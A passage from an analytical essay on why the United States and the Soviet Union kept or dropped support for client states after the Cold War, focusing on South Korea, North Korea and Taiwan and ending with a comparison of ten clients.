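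The choice of which forces to cut fits Wallander's distinction. The Bush Administration wanted to take most of the cuts from ground troops, which had one main use in South Korea, and to keep substantial air and naval forces, which it could use across the region.

The same plan gave several reasons for not leaving altogether. North Korea had more than a million men under arms. An American departure might tempt other powers to fill the gap and start an arms race. The administration also argued that "our military presence sets the stage for our economic involvement", since American trade across the Pacific exceeded $300 billion a year, one and a half times its trade across the Atlantic. This is some evidence for the economic integration explanation. But the Pentagon was defending its budget to a sceptical Congress, so it had reason to present the troops as good for business.

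In November 1991 Cheney suspended the second phase of the troop cuts. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Suspend Troop Cutback in South Korea* reports that American officials feared North Korea was close to building a nuclear weapon and thought further cuts would "send the wrong signal". A classified American assessment predicted that North Korea would be able to test a nuclear device by late 1994, but it did not test one until 2006. The suspension kept about 6,600 troops in South Korea who would otherwise have gone home by the end of 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Where a Bad Dream Lingers*.

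In February 1995 the U.S. Department of Defense's *United States Security Strategy for the East Asia-Pacific Region* (1995) replaced the plan, and the third phase never took place. An official said at a Pentagon briefing, published by the Nautilus Institute (1995), that the United States would keep its existing level of about 100,000 troops in the region "for the foreseeable future". This was close to the number that remained after the first phase and the closure of the Philippine bases. The department's *East Asian Strategy Report 1998* (1998) repeated the commitment.

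### Was it the threat or the institutions?

The stated reason for stopping the withdrawal was North Korea, and a comparison with Europe suggests that this was more than an excuse. NATO had far more elaborate institutions than the Korean alliance, but its main enemy had disappeared. Between 1990 and the mid-1990s, the number of American troops in Europe fell by about two-thirds, from over 300,000 to around 100,000, while the number in South Korea fell by about a sixth. Institutions may have helped NATO survive, but they did not keep most of the troops in Europe.

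The threat does not fully explain why the troops stayed. In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its known nuclear programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors. If the programme had been the only reason for suspending the withdrawal, Washington could then have resumed the withdrawal, but four months later the Pentagon committed to keeping the troops there. It had reason to be cautious, because North Korea's army was as large as before and the agreement might fail, as it did in 2002.

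Later cuts came while the danger was growing. From 2004 to 2008 the United States reduced its force in South Korea from about 37,500 to 28,500, partly because it needed soldiers for Iraq. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test during this withdrawal. Richard Nixon had also removed a division, about 20,000 men, in 1971, when South Korea was much weaker. The number of troops depends only loosely on the size of the threat and the closeness of the alliance.

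Walt attributes the continued American presence to concern about credibility. In 1997 he thought that South Korea needed American troops on its soil much less than before, but that officials feared a withdrawal would look like a loss of interest in East Asia and unsettle the whole region. This would explain why the Pentagon promised a round number of troops for the region instead of calculating how many South Korea's defence required. It also means that American support for South Korea depended partly on what Japan and others would conclude if that support ended.

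Institutional self-interest also played some part. According to The National Interest's *Unfreezing Korea*, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, remarked that he had only two "demons" left to justify the Pentagon's budget: Kim Il Sung of North Korea and Fidel Castro of Cuba. But the Pentagon had drawn up the withdrawal plan, though under pressure from Congress, and carried out its first phase.

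Washington could also remove long-established parts of the alliance quickly when it wanted to. It had kept nuclear weapons in South Korea since 1958. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw American tactical nuclear weapons from the field worldwide, and those in South Korea were gone by the end of the year. The National Security Archive describes the withdrawal as the basis for a diplomatic effort to get North Korea to give up the means of making its own nuclear weapons.

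The wartime command is the best evidence for institutional inertia. South Korea took back peacetime control of its forces in 1994. In 2007 the two governments agreed that it would take over wartime command in 2012, but they postponed the date to 2015 and then replaced it with conditions. South Korean governments asked for both delays, since an American commander makes it more likely that the United States would fight. An American general still held the post in 2026.

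North Korea's army seems to be the main reason that a large American force stayed in South Korea in the 1990s. The alliance's institutions had more influence on who commanded the force and how slowly that arrangement changed. They also gave Washington a working alliance to keep, which helps when a government is unsure what it will need. Without a hostile army across the border, the institutions would probably have preserved a treaty and some air bases, but not 37,000 troops.

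### How North Korea lost its patron

North Korea also had a defence treaty with a superpower. In July 1961, the Soviet Union promised it immediate military help if it was attacked. But Soviet troops had left in 1948, and the two countries had no combined command. Kim Il Sung, who played Moscow off against Beijing, did not want to depend too heavily on either.

In September 1990 the Soviet Union recognised South Korea. Moscow wanted South Korean money, as the Bush Administration had predicted in its April plan, and Seoul soon promised it $3 billion in loans. From 1991 Moscow also required North Korea to pay for its goods in hard currency at world prices. North Korea had little, and trade between the two countries fell by more than half that year. In 1995 Russia, which had taken over the Soviet Union's treaties, gave notice that it would not renew its alliance with North Korea, and the alliance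 lapsed in September 1996.

Moscow's shortage of money, which also ended its support for Cuba, explains much of this. The South Korean loans also made recognising South Korea attractive to a nearly bankrupt government. But poverty can't explain why Russia also gave up its promise to defend North Korea, which cost almost nothing in peacetime. Russia no longer had a reason to risk a war for the North, and the promise was an obstacle to better relations with the richer South.

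The treaty's design made it easy to drop. After its first ten years it continued in five-year terms, and either side could end it by giving notice before a term ran out. Leeds and Savun count an alliance that ends this way as fulfilled, not broken, even if one member has abandoned the other in practice. The American treaty with South Korea has no expiry date, so each president has less occasion to reconsider it, although either side can leave with a year's notice.

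Stronger institutions would probably not have preserved Soviet support for North Korea. The Warsaw Pact had a joint command and hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops stationed in its member states, but it dissolved in July 1991, and the last Russian troops left Germany in 1994. The new governments in Eastern Europe also wanted the troops to leave. Comparing the two Koreas therefore can't isolate the effect of institutions, because the United States and the Soviet Union also differed in their means and motives.

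North Korea's loss of Soviet support may also have helped South Korea keep American support. When the Soviet foreign minister came to Pyongyang in September 1990 to explain that Moscow would soon recognise Seoul, North Korean officials warned that they would have to develop the weapons for which they had relied on the alliance. Their nuclear programme was already well under way, but losing a protector gave them a stronger reason to continue it. Cheney stopped the American withdrawal from South Korea in November 1991 because of that programme.

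Moscow resumed its support when North Korea became useful again. In June 2024, during the war in Ukraine, Russia signed a new defence treaty with North Korea, which had been supplying it with shells and later sent more than 10,000 soldiers to fight for it. The two countries revived their alliance after a 28-year lapse without needing any surviving institutions. Pakistan regained American support in a similar way in 2001.

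### What South Korea pays to keep the troops

South Korea originally provided land for the bases, and the United States paid to run them. In 1991, South Korea agreed to contribute $150 million a year toward these costs. The Los Angeles Times put South Korea's share of the local-currency costs at about 25%, and Washington wanted to double that share over the next several years.

The Bush Administration had recommended asking allies for steady increases in their payments, with a clear purpose. It advised against telling them to pay more simply because they had the money, since they might see that as an attack on their sovereignty. South Korea's payments rose roughly as recommended for almost 30 years. It also paid about 90% of the nearly $11 billion cost of expanding Camp Humphreys, south of Seoul, into the largest American base overseas. South Korea's spending made the troops cheaper to keep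 and gave the United States a modern base that it would have to abandon if it left.

In 2019 President Donald Trump demanded that South Korea pay about $5 billion a year, around five times what it was then paying. South Korea refused, and the two governments settled in 2021, under President Joe Biden, for a rise of 13.9%. In 2024, before Trump's re-election, they signed another agreement that set the payment for 2026 at 1.52 trillion won (a little over $1 billion) and linked later increases to inflation. After adjusting for American inflation, the 2026 payment is about three times the 1991 payment. The number of troops has fallen since 1991, so the real payment per soldier has risen about fourfold.

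These payments reduce the cost of the troops to Washington, but they do not cover the whole cost of protecting South Korea. The United States still pays the soldiers' salaries and buys their equipment. It would pay much of this even if they were based at home, so it would save money by bringing them back only if it also disbanded their units.

### Congress changes sides

In 1989 Congress pressed a reluctant Pentagon to cut its forces in Asia. But from 2018, when Trump was talking about bringing the troops home from South Korea, Congress used the annual defence budget to stop him from making large cuts. The restriction first applied to cuts below 22,000 troops, and the following year Congress raised that threshold to 28,500, the number then in the country. Congress later let the restriction lapse, but restored it in December 2025, after Trump had returned to office.

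The 2025 law bars the Pentagon from using that year's money to cut American forces in South Korea below 28,500 troops unless it certifies to Congress that the cut serves American national security and that it has consulted its allies. The law similarly protects the agreed conditions for transferring wartime command to South Korea. A determined president could still have the Pentagon make the certification, so the law is more likely to delay a cut and make it embarrassing than to prevent it.

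By law, the president must make a certification before cutting support for South Korea, so if he does nothing the troops stay. The Pressler Amendment had the opposite effect for Pakistan, whose aid stopped when the president did not certify. Congress has also protected Taiwan's access to American arms by statute, without a defence treaty. Such protections may do more to preserve support than a shared headquarters, which cannot stop a president from withdrawing troops.

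### The demands of 2025 and 2026

Before his re-election, Trump called South Korea a "money machine" and said it should pay $10 billion a year for the troops. Once in office, he sought much larger sums through trade. In July 2025 South Korea promised to invest $350 billion, nearly a fifth of its annual output, in the United States, and Trump lowered a threatened tariff on South Korean goods from 25% to 15%.

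The two governments published the details that November. South Korea would invest $200 billion in cash, at no more than $20 billion a year, and put $150 billion into shipbuilding. In the same document, South Korea set out plans to raise its military spending to 3.5% of output, buy $25 billion of American arms by 2030 and provide $33 billion in "comprehensive support" for the American forces. In return, the United States repeated its promise to defend the country, including with nuclear weapons, and backed South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines.

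Not all of the $350 billion should be counted as payment for protection. The investments are supposed to earn a return, which South Korea will share with the United States, and Japan and the European Union made similar promises to reduce American tariffs on their own goods. But South Korea was negotiating with the country that defends it, which must have made a long trade dispute look more dangerous. The cash investments alone could reach about 19 times what South Korea pays each year for the troops.

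In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise the tariff back to 25% because South Korea's parliament had not yet passed a law to carry out the investments. America's Supreme Court weakened the threat in February by ruling that the emergency powers he had used for many of his tariffs did not authorise them. Parliament still passed the law in March. South Korea still had reason to avoid a quarrel, since the ruling did not affect the separate American tariffs on cars, one of South Korea's largest exports.

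The alliance's institutions did not prevent these demands. They may have made South Korea easier to pressure, because its forces rely on American commanders, aircraft and intelligence that would take many years to replace. The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 said that South Korea could take primary responsibility for deterring the North with "more limited" American support. Cheney had told reporters in Seoul much the same thing in February 1990.

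## How did Taiwan keep support without a defence treaty?

Taiwan lost its defence treaty with the United States a decade before the Cold War ended. Its government, the Republic of China, had fled to the island in 1949 after losing a civil war to the Communists, and for thirty years the United States recognised it as the government of all China. But by the 1970s China and the Soviet Union had become enemies, and the United States wanted China on its side. On 1 January 1979 President Jimmy Carter recognised the People's Republic instead. He gave the year's notice that the 1954 treaty required, so it ended on 1 January 1980. He also withdrew the last American troops from the island.

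Most American clients gained from the rivalry with Moscow, but Taiwan suffered because US support for it was an obstacle to working with China, a more useful partner. In the invented example, suppose a client has an intrinsic value of 3 and costs 2 to support, and a third country will help against the rival only if the patron drops the client. If that help is worth 4, the patron gives up a total of 6 to keep a client worth 3, so it should drop the client. If the rival then collapses and the help is worth only 0.5, the total falls to 2.5 and the client is worth supporting again, although nothing about it has changed.

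In 1979 the United States was able to establish diplomatic relations with Beijing without ending arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing insisted that Washington break off relations with Taiwan, end the defence treaty and remove its troops. It also objected to the arms sales, but agreed to normal relations with that dispute unresolved. Carter paused new sales for a year and then resumed them.

### What Congress wrote in 1979

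In July 1978 the Senate had voted 94 to 0 that Carter should consult it before changing the treaty. He announced the change that December, while Congress was in recess. His draft bill on relations with Taiwan replaced the embassy with an unofficial office but did not deal with Taiwan's security. Congress added security provisions and passed the bill by 339 votes to 50 in the House and 85 to 4 in the Senate, more than enough to override a veto. Some members had long supported Taiwan or distrusted Beijing. Others accepted the recognition of Beijing but feared that other allies would stop trusting American promises.

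The law, U.S. Congress' *Taiwan Relations Act* (1979), contains four main provisions on security.

| Subject | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | The United States will make available what Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability" | Which arms, how many and how soon |
| Who decides | The president and Congress, based solely on their judgment of Taiwan's needs | What happens if the president proposes nothing |
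| Threats to Taiwan | The president must promptly inform Congress, and together they decide on "appropriate action" | Whether the United States would fight |
| American forces | It is American policy to keep the capacity to resist force or coercion against Taiwan | The size and location of those forces |

Neither the 1954 defence treaty nor the Taiwan Relations Act automatically committed the United States to war. The treaty left the response to each side's constitutional processes, but each side did declare that it would act against an armed attack. The Act contains no such promise. This uncertainty may be useful to Washington because it discourages Beijing from attacking but does not assure Taiwan of help if Taiwan provokes an attack by declaring independence.

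The Taiwan Relations Act protects arms sales less than it appears to, because a large sale can go ahead only after the administration formally notifies Congress. If the president does nothing, Taiwan does not get the weapons, whereas American troops stay in South Korea unless a president withdraws them.

Ronald Reagan soon used the freedom the Act gave him. In a joint statement with China in August 1982, he said that arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed the level of recent years and would gradually fall. He also gave Taiwan the Six Assurances, a set of nonbinding promises, including one that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing about the sales. American arms sales to Taiwan fell from $707 million in 1984 to $497 million in 1991, according to *National Security Decision-Making and Electoral Politics* (Norris, 1995), an essay for the US military's National War College. American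 support for Taiwan was therefore shrinking in the last years of the Cold War, while Egypt and Israel were receiving large, steady grants.

### The F-16s and the Texas vote

Taiwan had wanted a modern American fighter since 1980. In 1982 Reagan refused to sell it one, but he let an American company, General Dynamics, help Taiwan design its own. By the early 1990s Taiwan was losing faith in that project, and its old F-104s were crashing too often. Meanwhile, China was buying Su-27 fighters from Russia, which needed the money. Taiwan asked to buy F-16s and, when Washington kept refusing, opened talks with France about the Mirage 2000-5.

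General Dynamics, which built the F-16 in Fort Worth, Texas, announced on 29 July 1992 that it would cut 5,800 jobs by the end of 1994 because orders were falling. President George H. W. Bush was running for re-election and needed to win Texas, his adopted home state. Two of the state's leading Democrats, Senator Lloyd Bentsen and Governor Ann Richards, blamed him for blocking the sale of F-16s to Taiwan. On 30 July Bush told Texas radio stations that he was reconsidering the sale. More than 100 members of Congress then signed a letter supporting it.

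On 2 September Bush announced at the factory that he would sell Taiwan 150 F-16s. The deal was worth almost $6 billion, about twelve times Taiwan's American arms purchases in 1991, and officials expected it to support 10,000 jobs. Bush said in *Remarks to General Dynamics Employees in Fort Worth, Texas* (1992) that American policy towards China and the 1982 statement had not changed. The sale is hard to reconcile with the statement's promise to reduce arms sales, but a senior official told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that the United States had always understood the statement to allow replacing equipment when spare parts ran out.

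Norris concludes that domestic politics was decisive. He interviewed officials and drew partly on his own memory of the discussions. The State Department opposed the sale, while the Pentagon and the White House's Asia director supported it. Their committee was still meeting when the White House abruptly asked for the committee's paper. One Pentagon official thought from the start that Bush had already decided. On the day of the announcement, Bush was 19 points behind in the polls, and he also promised farmers another $1 billion in wheat subsidies.

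The election determined the timing, but Taiwan might have got the planes anyway. Norris reports that officials had been discussing whether to approve them after the election. The Pentagon had already confirmed that Taiwan needed them, according to a later commentary by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Norris adds that China had lost much of its value to Washington when the Soviet threat ended, so Washington had less to lose by offending it than in 1982.

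The Heritage commentary compares the 1992 sale with a later request for F-16s under Bush's son, George W. Bush. Jobs at the same factory were at risk, but the younger Bush did not approve the sale. He had already won his second term and wanted Beijing's help in restraining North Korea's nuclear programme. This suggests that Texas jobs mattered most when a president faced an election and had little need of China. Taiwan did not get approval for more new F-16s until 2019, during Donald Trump's first trade war with China.

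The French offer also helped Taiwan in 1992. According to a document held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, Taiwan would buy elsewhere if it could not have the F-16, and American jobs would suffer. Taiwan could turn to another supplier even though no other power was competing with Washington for its loyalty. It bought 60 Mirages as well as the F-16s, and Beijing retaliated against French companies. In January 1994 France promised to authorise no more arms sales to Taiwan, which left the island almost entirely dependent on American weapons.

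### A visa and two aircraft carriers

In 1995 Lee Teng-hui, Taiwan's president, wanted to attend a reunion at Cornell University, where he had earned his doctorate. The Clinton administration had told Beijing that a visit would be inconsistent with Washington's unofficial relations with Taiwan. But in May the House voted 396 to 0, and the Senate 97 to 1, to urge Clinton to admit him. Neither vote was binding, but Clinton granted the visa within two weeks of the Senate vote, and Lee spoke at Cornell in June.

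A Taiwanese institute with ties to Lee's party had hired a Washington lobbying firm, Cassidy & Associates, for $4.5 million over three years. The lobbying may have helped put the visit on Congress's agenda, but it probably didn't need to persuade many members. Few wanted to defend keeping an elected leader away from his old university to please the government that had killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The vote also carried little political risk for them, because Clinton would have to deal with the consequences.

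China recalled its ambassador and in July 1995 began firing missiles into the sea north of Taiwan. In March 1996, just before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, it fired more into waters near the island's two main ports. Clinton sent the aircraft carriers *Independence*, from the western Pacific, and *Nimitz*, from the Persian Gulf, with their escorts. They stayed out of the strait between Taiwan and the mainland. The crisis passed, and Lee won the election with 54% of the vote.

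The Taiwan Relations Act required the United States to keep forces able to respond, but it did not require Clinton to send the carriers. The carriers would hardly have been necessary if China was only trying to scare voters. American officials seem to have worried that doing nothing would make Japan and others doubt the United States, the same concern that Walt saw behind the American presence in South Korea. Taiwan had therefore regained some military protection without a treaty.

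Taiwan did not regain the diplomatic standing it had lost. In 1998, during a visit to China, Clinton said publicly that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence or its membership in international organisations that require statehood.

### Democracy or a new rival?

Taiwan was a one-party state under martial law in 1979, so democracy can't explain why American support survived that year. The government lifted martial law in 1987 and held the first election for the whole legislature in December 1992, three months after Bush's announcement. Bush did praise Taiwan's "dramatic evolution toward democracy" in Fort Worth, and Norris thinks that democratization had greatly widened Taiwan's support in Washington. The clearest evidence for this is the visa votes of 1995, because it is difficult to imagine 396 votes for admitting the dictator who had ruled Taiwan twenty years earlier.

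Democracy was not enough to keep American support for other clients. Pakistan returned to elected government in 1988 and lost its American aid two years later. The Philippines overthrew its dictator in 1986, and its new democratic Senate ended the agreement on American bases. Taiwan's democracy seems to have mattered so much in Congress partly because its opponent was an unpopular dictatorship.

American leaders in the 1990s were more hopeful about China than afraid of it, so rivalry with China does not explain their support for Taiwan in that decade. Clinton stopped tying China's trade privileges to human rights in 1994, and Congress made those privileges permanent in 2000. But Washington no longer needed China against the Soviet Union, so it was freer to quarrel with Beijing over Taiwan even before it regarded China as a major threat.

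Arms sales have since tended to slow when Washington wanted something from Beijing. The German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*, a policy analysis from November 2026, lists pauses in 2005–06, 2007–08 and 2011–15, and often attributes them to American fears of losing Chinese cooperation. Taiwan's opposition parties also contributed by blocking money for weapons for several years after 2004. Still, Taiwan was a full democracy throughout, and the pattern suggests that democracy won it many supporters in Congress but did not stop presidents from trading some of its interests for China's help.

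From about 2017, American governments treated China as their main rival, so keeping Taiwan out of Chinese control became more valuable to them. If China took the island, the Chinese navy and air force would have bases on the Pacific side of the chain of islands that runs from Japan to the Philippines. This rivalry can help explain the larger arms sales since 2019, but not those of 1992.

### The chip industry as protection

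Another reason for supporting Taiwan is economic, because modern economies depend on its factories. The journalist Craig Addison called this a "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. In its simplest form, the argument is that a war or blockade would cut off much of the world's supply of advanced chips, which comes from Taiwan. American companies would lose chips they cannot get elsewhere, so Washington has reason to prevent an attack. Chinese companies would lose them too, so Beijing has reason not to attack.

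Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking depends on which chips count as advanced. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making logic chips, which do calculations, with processes below 10 nanometres. (A smaller number means a newer process, which usually fits more circuits on a chip.) Their 2024 report put the figure at 69% for 2022. Processes below 10 nanometres now span several generations, and Taiwan's lead is greatest in the newest. NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump* reported in November 2026 that Taiwan still makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, for companies including Nvidia and Apple. One company, TSMC, makes most of them.

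Census Bureau statistics only partly support the argument that China has been a much larger trading partner than Taiwan, so trade should have led Washington to side with Beijing. The figures are total American imports and exports of goods, not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Trade with Taiwan | Trade with China |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $40 billion | $33 billion |
| 1994 | $44 billion | $48 billion |
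| 2000 | $65 billion | $116 billion |
| 2024 | $159 billion | $582 billion |

Taiwan was still the larger trading partner of the United States when Bush sold it the F-16s, but China overtook it by 1994, before Washington granted Lee Teng-hui a visa and sent aircraft carriers to the area. By 2000, American companies also saw far more room to grow in China. If total trade decided whom the United States supported, Washington would have moved away from Taiwan at some point in these years.

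The total may be the wrong measure, because some goods are easier to replace than others. An importer can find another supplier of shoes, but a company that designs AI chips has nowhere else to get enough of them made. Advanced chipmaking is close to being a chokepoint, a needed input that only one supplier, or one united group of suppliers, can provide. But Taiwan does not control all of it, because TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, as well as American design software and equipment. The United States could shut down Taiwan's advanced factories by cutting off these supplies, though doing so would badly hurt American companies.

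Washington also has a reason to reduce its dependence on Taiwan's chips. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), TSMC raised its planned American investment to $265 billion in July 2026. Its Arizona site already makes advanced chips. The consultants' 2024 report predicted that the American share of capacity below 10 nanometres would rise from almost nothing to 28% by 2032, while Taiwan's would fall to 47%, which is still very large. The Arizona factories will need engineers and suppliers in Taiwan for years, and Taiwan's government says that TSMC's most advanced technology will stay on the island, according to Focus Taiwan. But if the argument is right, each new factory in Arizona slightly weakens Washington's reason to keep supporting Taiwan.

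Some American officials deny that concentrating chip production in Taiwan makes the island safer. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that American factories make half of the chips the United States needs. He asked how the country could defend Taiwan if it had to get almost all of its chips from there during a war. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a Taipei trade show in September 2026 that "concentration without resilience is a vulnerability", according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s chip prowess is built on democracy and rule of law* (2026).

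The argument also doesn't explain why the United States would arm Taiwan, even though the chips give it a strong interest in what happens there. Chip buyers need peace in the Taiwan Strait and uninterrupted deliveries, and a president might think he could protect the supply better by limiting arms sales and keeping on good terms with Beijing.

Taiwan's main economic attraction to Washington in 1992 was as a customer. It had $78 billion in foreign currency reserves, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Taiwan Arms Deals Open Doors to Civilian Contracts* (1994), American officials hoped that the F-16 sale would help American companies win civilian work there, including a nuclear power plant. General Electric won the contract for the plant's reactors in 1996. These interests favoured arms sales, but companies that wanted to sell to China had reason to oppose them. Taiwan's chip industry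 can't explain American support in this period. Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 with help from Taiwan's government, and in the 1990s it was still behind the leading American and Japanese chipmakers. It did not take a clear technical lead until the late 2010s.

Taiwan's chips may explain part of the American support today, but it is hard to tell how much because Taiwan's technical lead and the American rivalry with China grew at the same time. In 2026 Trump held up a large arms package for Taiwan even though the AI industry needed more Taiwanese chips than ever, which suggests that dependence on chips is not enough to secure support.

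### What Taiwan paid in trade and investment

Trump has often accused Taiwan of "stealing" the American chip business. In April 2025 he announced a tariff of 32% on Taiwanese goods, which he lowered to 20% that August. An agreement in January 2026 cut it to 15%. In return, Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan would guarantee another $250 billion of credit for further investment, according to Boursorama's *Taïwan se dit confiant quant au maintien des droits de douane*, a Reuters report. The direct investment alone equals more than a quarter of Taiwan's annual output, a larger share than South Korea promised. But most of it comes from companies that expect a profit, and TSMC might have built some of the factories anyway to be near its customers.

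Taiwan got a general tariff of 15%, no better than Japan, South Korea and the European Union got. But it did secure preferential treatment for chips and other technology, which make up over 70% of its exports to the United States. That could prove valuable, since Lutnick said in September 2026 that tariffs were coming for companies that don't make chips in America (*Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure*, The Straits Times, 2026).

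Since the Supreme Court ruled against many of his tariffs in February 2026, Trump has been replacing them under other laws. In July the United States imposed a 10% duty on certain goods from Taiwan and many other economies. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun called it provisional, pending an American investigation into excess manufacturing capacity (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026)). In late November the administration proposed maximum rates of 20% to 40% for 14 trading partners but said it intended to respect the lower limits in existing deals. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US* reports that Taiwan expected to stay at 15%. The United States had not yet announced its separate tariffs on chips.

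Taiwan has also promised to help the United States restrict China's access to technology. It plans to criminalise sending restricted AI hardware to China without permission, partly because of commitments in its trade agreement (The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*). This makes Taiwan more useful to Washington, but it also means China would lose less in a war that stopped Taiwan's production. That weakens the argument that China's need for Taiwanese chips deters it from attacking.

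### The arms package and the summits of 2026

In December 2025 the Trump administration approved $11.1 billion of arms for Taiwan, the largest such sale ever. In January 2026 leaders in Congress informally cleared another package, worth about $14 billion, which includes Patriot missiles and an air defence radar system. Trump never sent Congress the formal notice that the second sale requires.

Trump visited Beijing in May and heard Xi Jinping's objections to the arms package for Taiwan. Afterwards he said he had not decided about it, and that the last thing the United States needed was a war 9,500 miles away (WTOP News' *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying US-China ties* (2026), an Associated Press report). He later called the package a "very good negotiating chip". This is hard to reconcile with the Taiwan Relations Act, under which arms decisions should depend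 solely on Taiwan's needs. Discussing the sales with Xi also conflicts with at least the spirit of the Six Assurances. The administration's official reason for the delay is that American forces need the munitions for the war with Iran. That may be partly true, but it does not explain why Trump called the package a negotiating chip.

Xi came to Washington for a second summit in late September. He urged Trump to oppose Taiwanese independence, which would go further than the usual American position of not supporting it. Trump did not adopt the wording, according to the German Marshall Fund. David Perdue, the American ambassador to China, said the two men discussed arms sales whenever they met and that Trump had asked Xi if he would like to buy American weapons (Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump offered to sell arms to Xi* (2026)). The State Department denied any such offer or plan and said American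 law prohibits it. Perdue also said policy on Taiwan had not changed. The day after the summit, a senior Taiwanese diplomat argued that arming Taiwan served American interests because it protected the island's freedom and its supply of chips to the world (AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026)).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi told the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and that Trump said his country does not support "Taiwan independence". If the account is accurate, Trump repeated what Clinton had said in 1998 and made no new verbal concession to Xi.

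The $14 billion package was still on hold in late November. Before the September summit, four Republicans in Congress had called on the administration to release it and other stalled aid. The Democrats' midterm victory did not obviously help, because a new majority could not send the notice for Trump. CNA's *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election* reports that Taiwanese officials thought the sale might slip into 2027. Ronan Fu, a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, expected Washington to split the package into smaller sales worth roughly the same in total.

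## Which explanation fits all the cases, and did leverage survive too?

Each client that kept its patron's support seems to suggest a different explanation: the canal for Egypt, the lobby for Israel, the joint command for South Korea and trade for Taiwan. Each explanation needs checking against the other clients, because one that fits only a single client may do little more than describe it.

### Ten clients and six conditions

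The ratings below are judgements, and all but those in the last column describe the 1990s. For Cuba and North Korea, they refer to the relationship with Moscow. A local threat means any nearby enemy of the client that outlasted the Cold War.

| Client | Support by 2000 | Intrinsic value | Local threat | Lobby | Institutions | Economic integration | New rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Kept | Disputed | Yes | Strong | Some | Some | Terrorism, from 2001 |
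| Egypt | Kept | Yes | Weak | Borrowed from Israel and arms makers | Some | Little | Terrorism, from 2001 |
| South Korea | Kept | Some | Yes | Weak | Strong | Strong | China, from about 2017 |
| Taiwan | Kept | Some | Yes | Some | A law but no treaty | Strong | China, from about 2017 |
| Philippines | Partial | Some | Not until 1995 | Weak | Strong until 1991 | Some | China, from the 2010s |
| Pakistan | Lost | Little | Yes | Weak | Weak | Little | Terrorism, from 2001 |
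| El Salvador | Lost | Little | Not after 1992 | Weak | Weak | Little | None |
| Zaire | Lost | Some | Rebels from 1996 | Weak | Weak | Little | None |
| Cuba | Lost | Some | Yes | None | Weak | One-sided | None |
| North Korea | Partial | Little | Yes | None | A treaty only | One-sided | The West, from 2022 |

Intrinsic value comes closest to being a trait shared by all the clients that kept their support, though Israel's is disputed. Some clients that lost support had it too. Zaire had copper and cobalt, and the Philippines had harbours that the US Navy wanted to keep. Russia ended Cuba's subsidies but kept a listening station outside Havana until about 2002, reportedly paying as much as $200 million a year in rent. That was a small fraction of what Cuba had once received, as one would expect if a patron pays only for what it still wants.

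A client's intrinsic value is too easy to infer from whether its patron kept supporting it. If Washington had dropped Egypt in 1990, historians might now say that the United States didn't need Egypt because an 1888 convention kept the Suez Canal open anyway.

Clients that lost support were about as likely to still face a local threat as those that kept it. Pakistan still faced India, North Korea faced South Korea and the American army, and Cuba faced the United States, but after the Cold War their patrons had little interest in opposing those enemies. Israel, South Korea and Taiwan had enemies that Washington also wanted to hold back. Egypt did too if Iraq counts, although Iraq threatened Egypt's friends in the Gulf more than Egypt itself.

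With that change, the condition separates the four survivors from the other six clients perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If four of the ten had kept their support at random, a condition fixed in advance would have had a 1 in 210 chance of picking out exactly those four, but this one took its final form after the results were known, and Egypt fits it only loosely. Six yes-or-no conditions can also combine in 64 ways, so ten clients leave most combinations unobserved. The four survivors also aren't independent of one another, since part of Egypt's value to Washington comes from Israel.

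A few cases help mainly to rule claims out, since one exception refutes a claim that a factor is always necessary or always enough to keep a patron's support. South Korea kept its American troops without a strong lobby, and Egypt kept its aid although it traded little with the United States, so neither a lobby nor heavy trade was necessary. The Philippines had a treaty and two enormous bases but lost the bases, so having both wasn't enough. Economic integration might still be enough by itself, since both clients with strong two-way trade kept their support, but both also had a hostile neighbour. Cuba did most of its trade with the Soviet bloc, but the dependence was one-sided, and ending that trade ruined Cuba's economy without doing much harm to Moscow's.

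Continued support for South Korea and Israel has too many possible causes to separate. South Korea had an enemy, strong institutions and growing trade, while Israel had an enemy, a lobby and a capable army. Egypt is a better test of intrinsic value because fewer other factors protected its aid.

Some of the columns also overlap. Turney's *Putting Power on Paper* describes an unequal alliance as an exchange in which the stronger state extends the reach of its foreign policy and the weaker one gets protection. Among two-member alliances from 1815 to 2003, Turney found that unequal alliances had peacetime institutions more often than equal ones, and that those institutions were deeper. If strong states build commands and bases where they want influence, a joint command is partly a sign of the client's value. Comparing clients with and without such institutions would then overstate the institutions'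 effect, because some of it would come from the client's value.

### Three pairs of clients

Comparing similar clients can rule out some of the competing causes. Egypt and Pakistan were both clients of the United States, and in 1988 both received large amounts of American military aid and flew American F-16s. Neither hosted a large American garrison or had a defence treaty with a joint command. Yet President George H. W. Bush asked Congress to forgive Egypt's debts in the same autumn that he let Pakistan's aid lapse.

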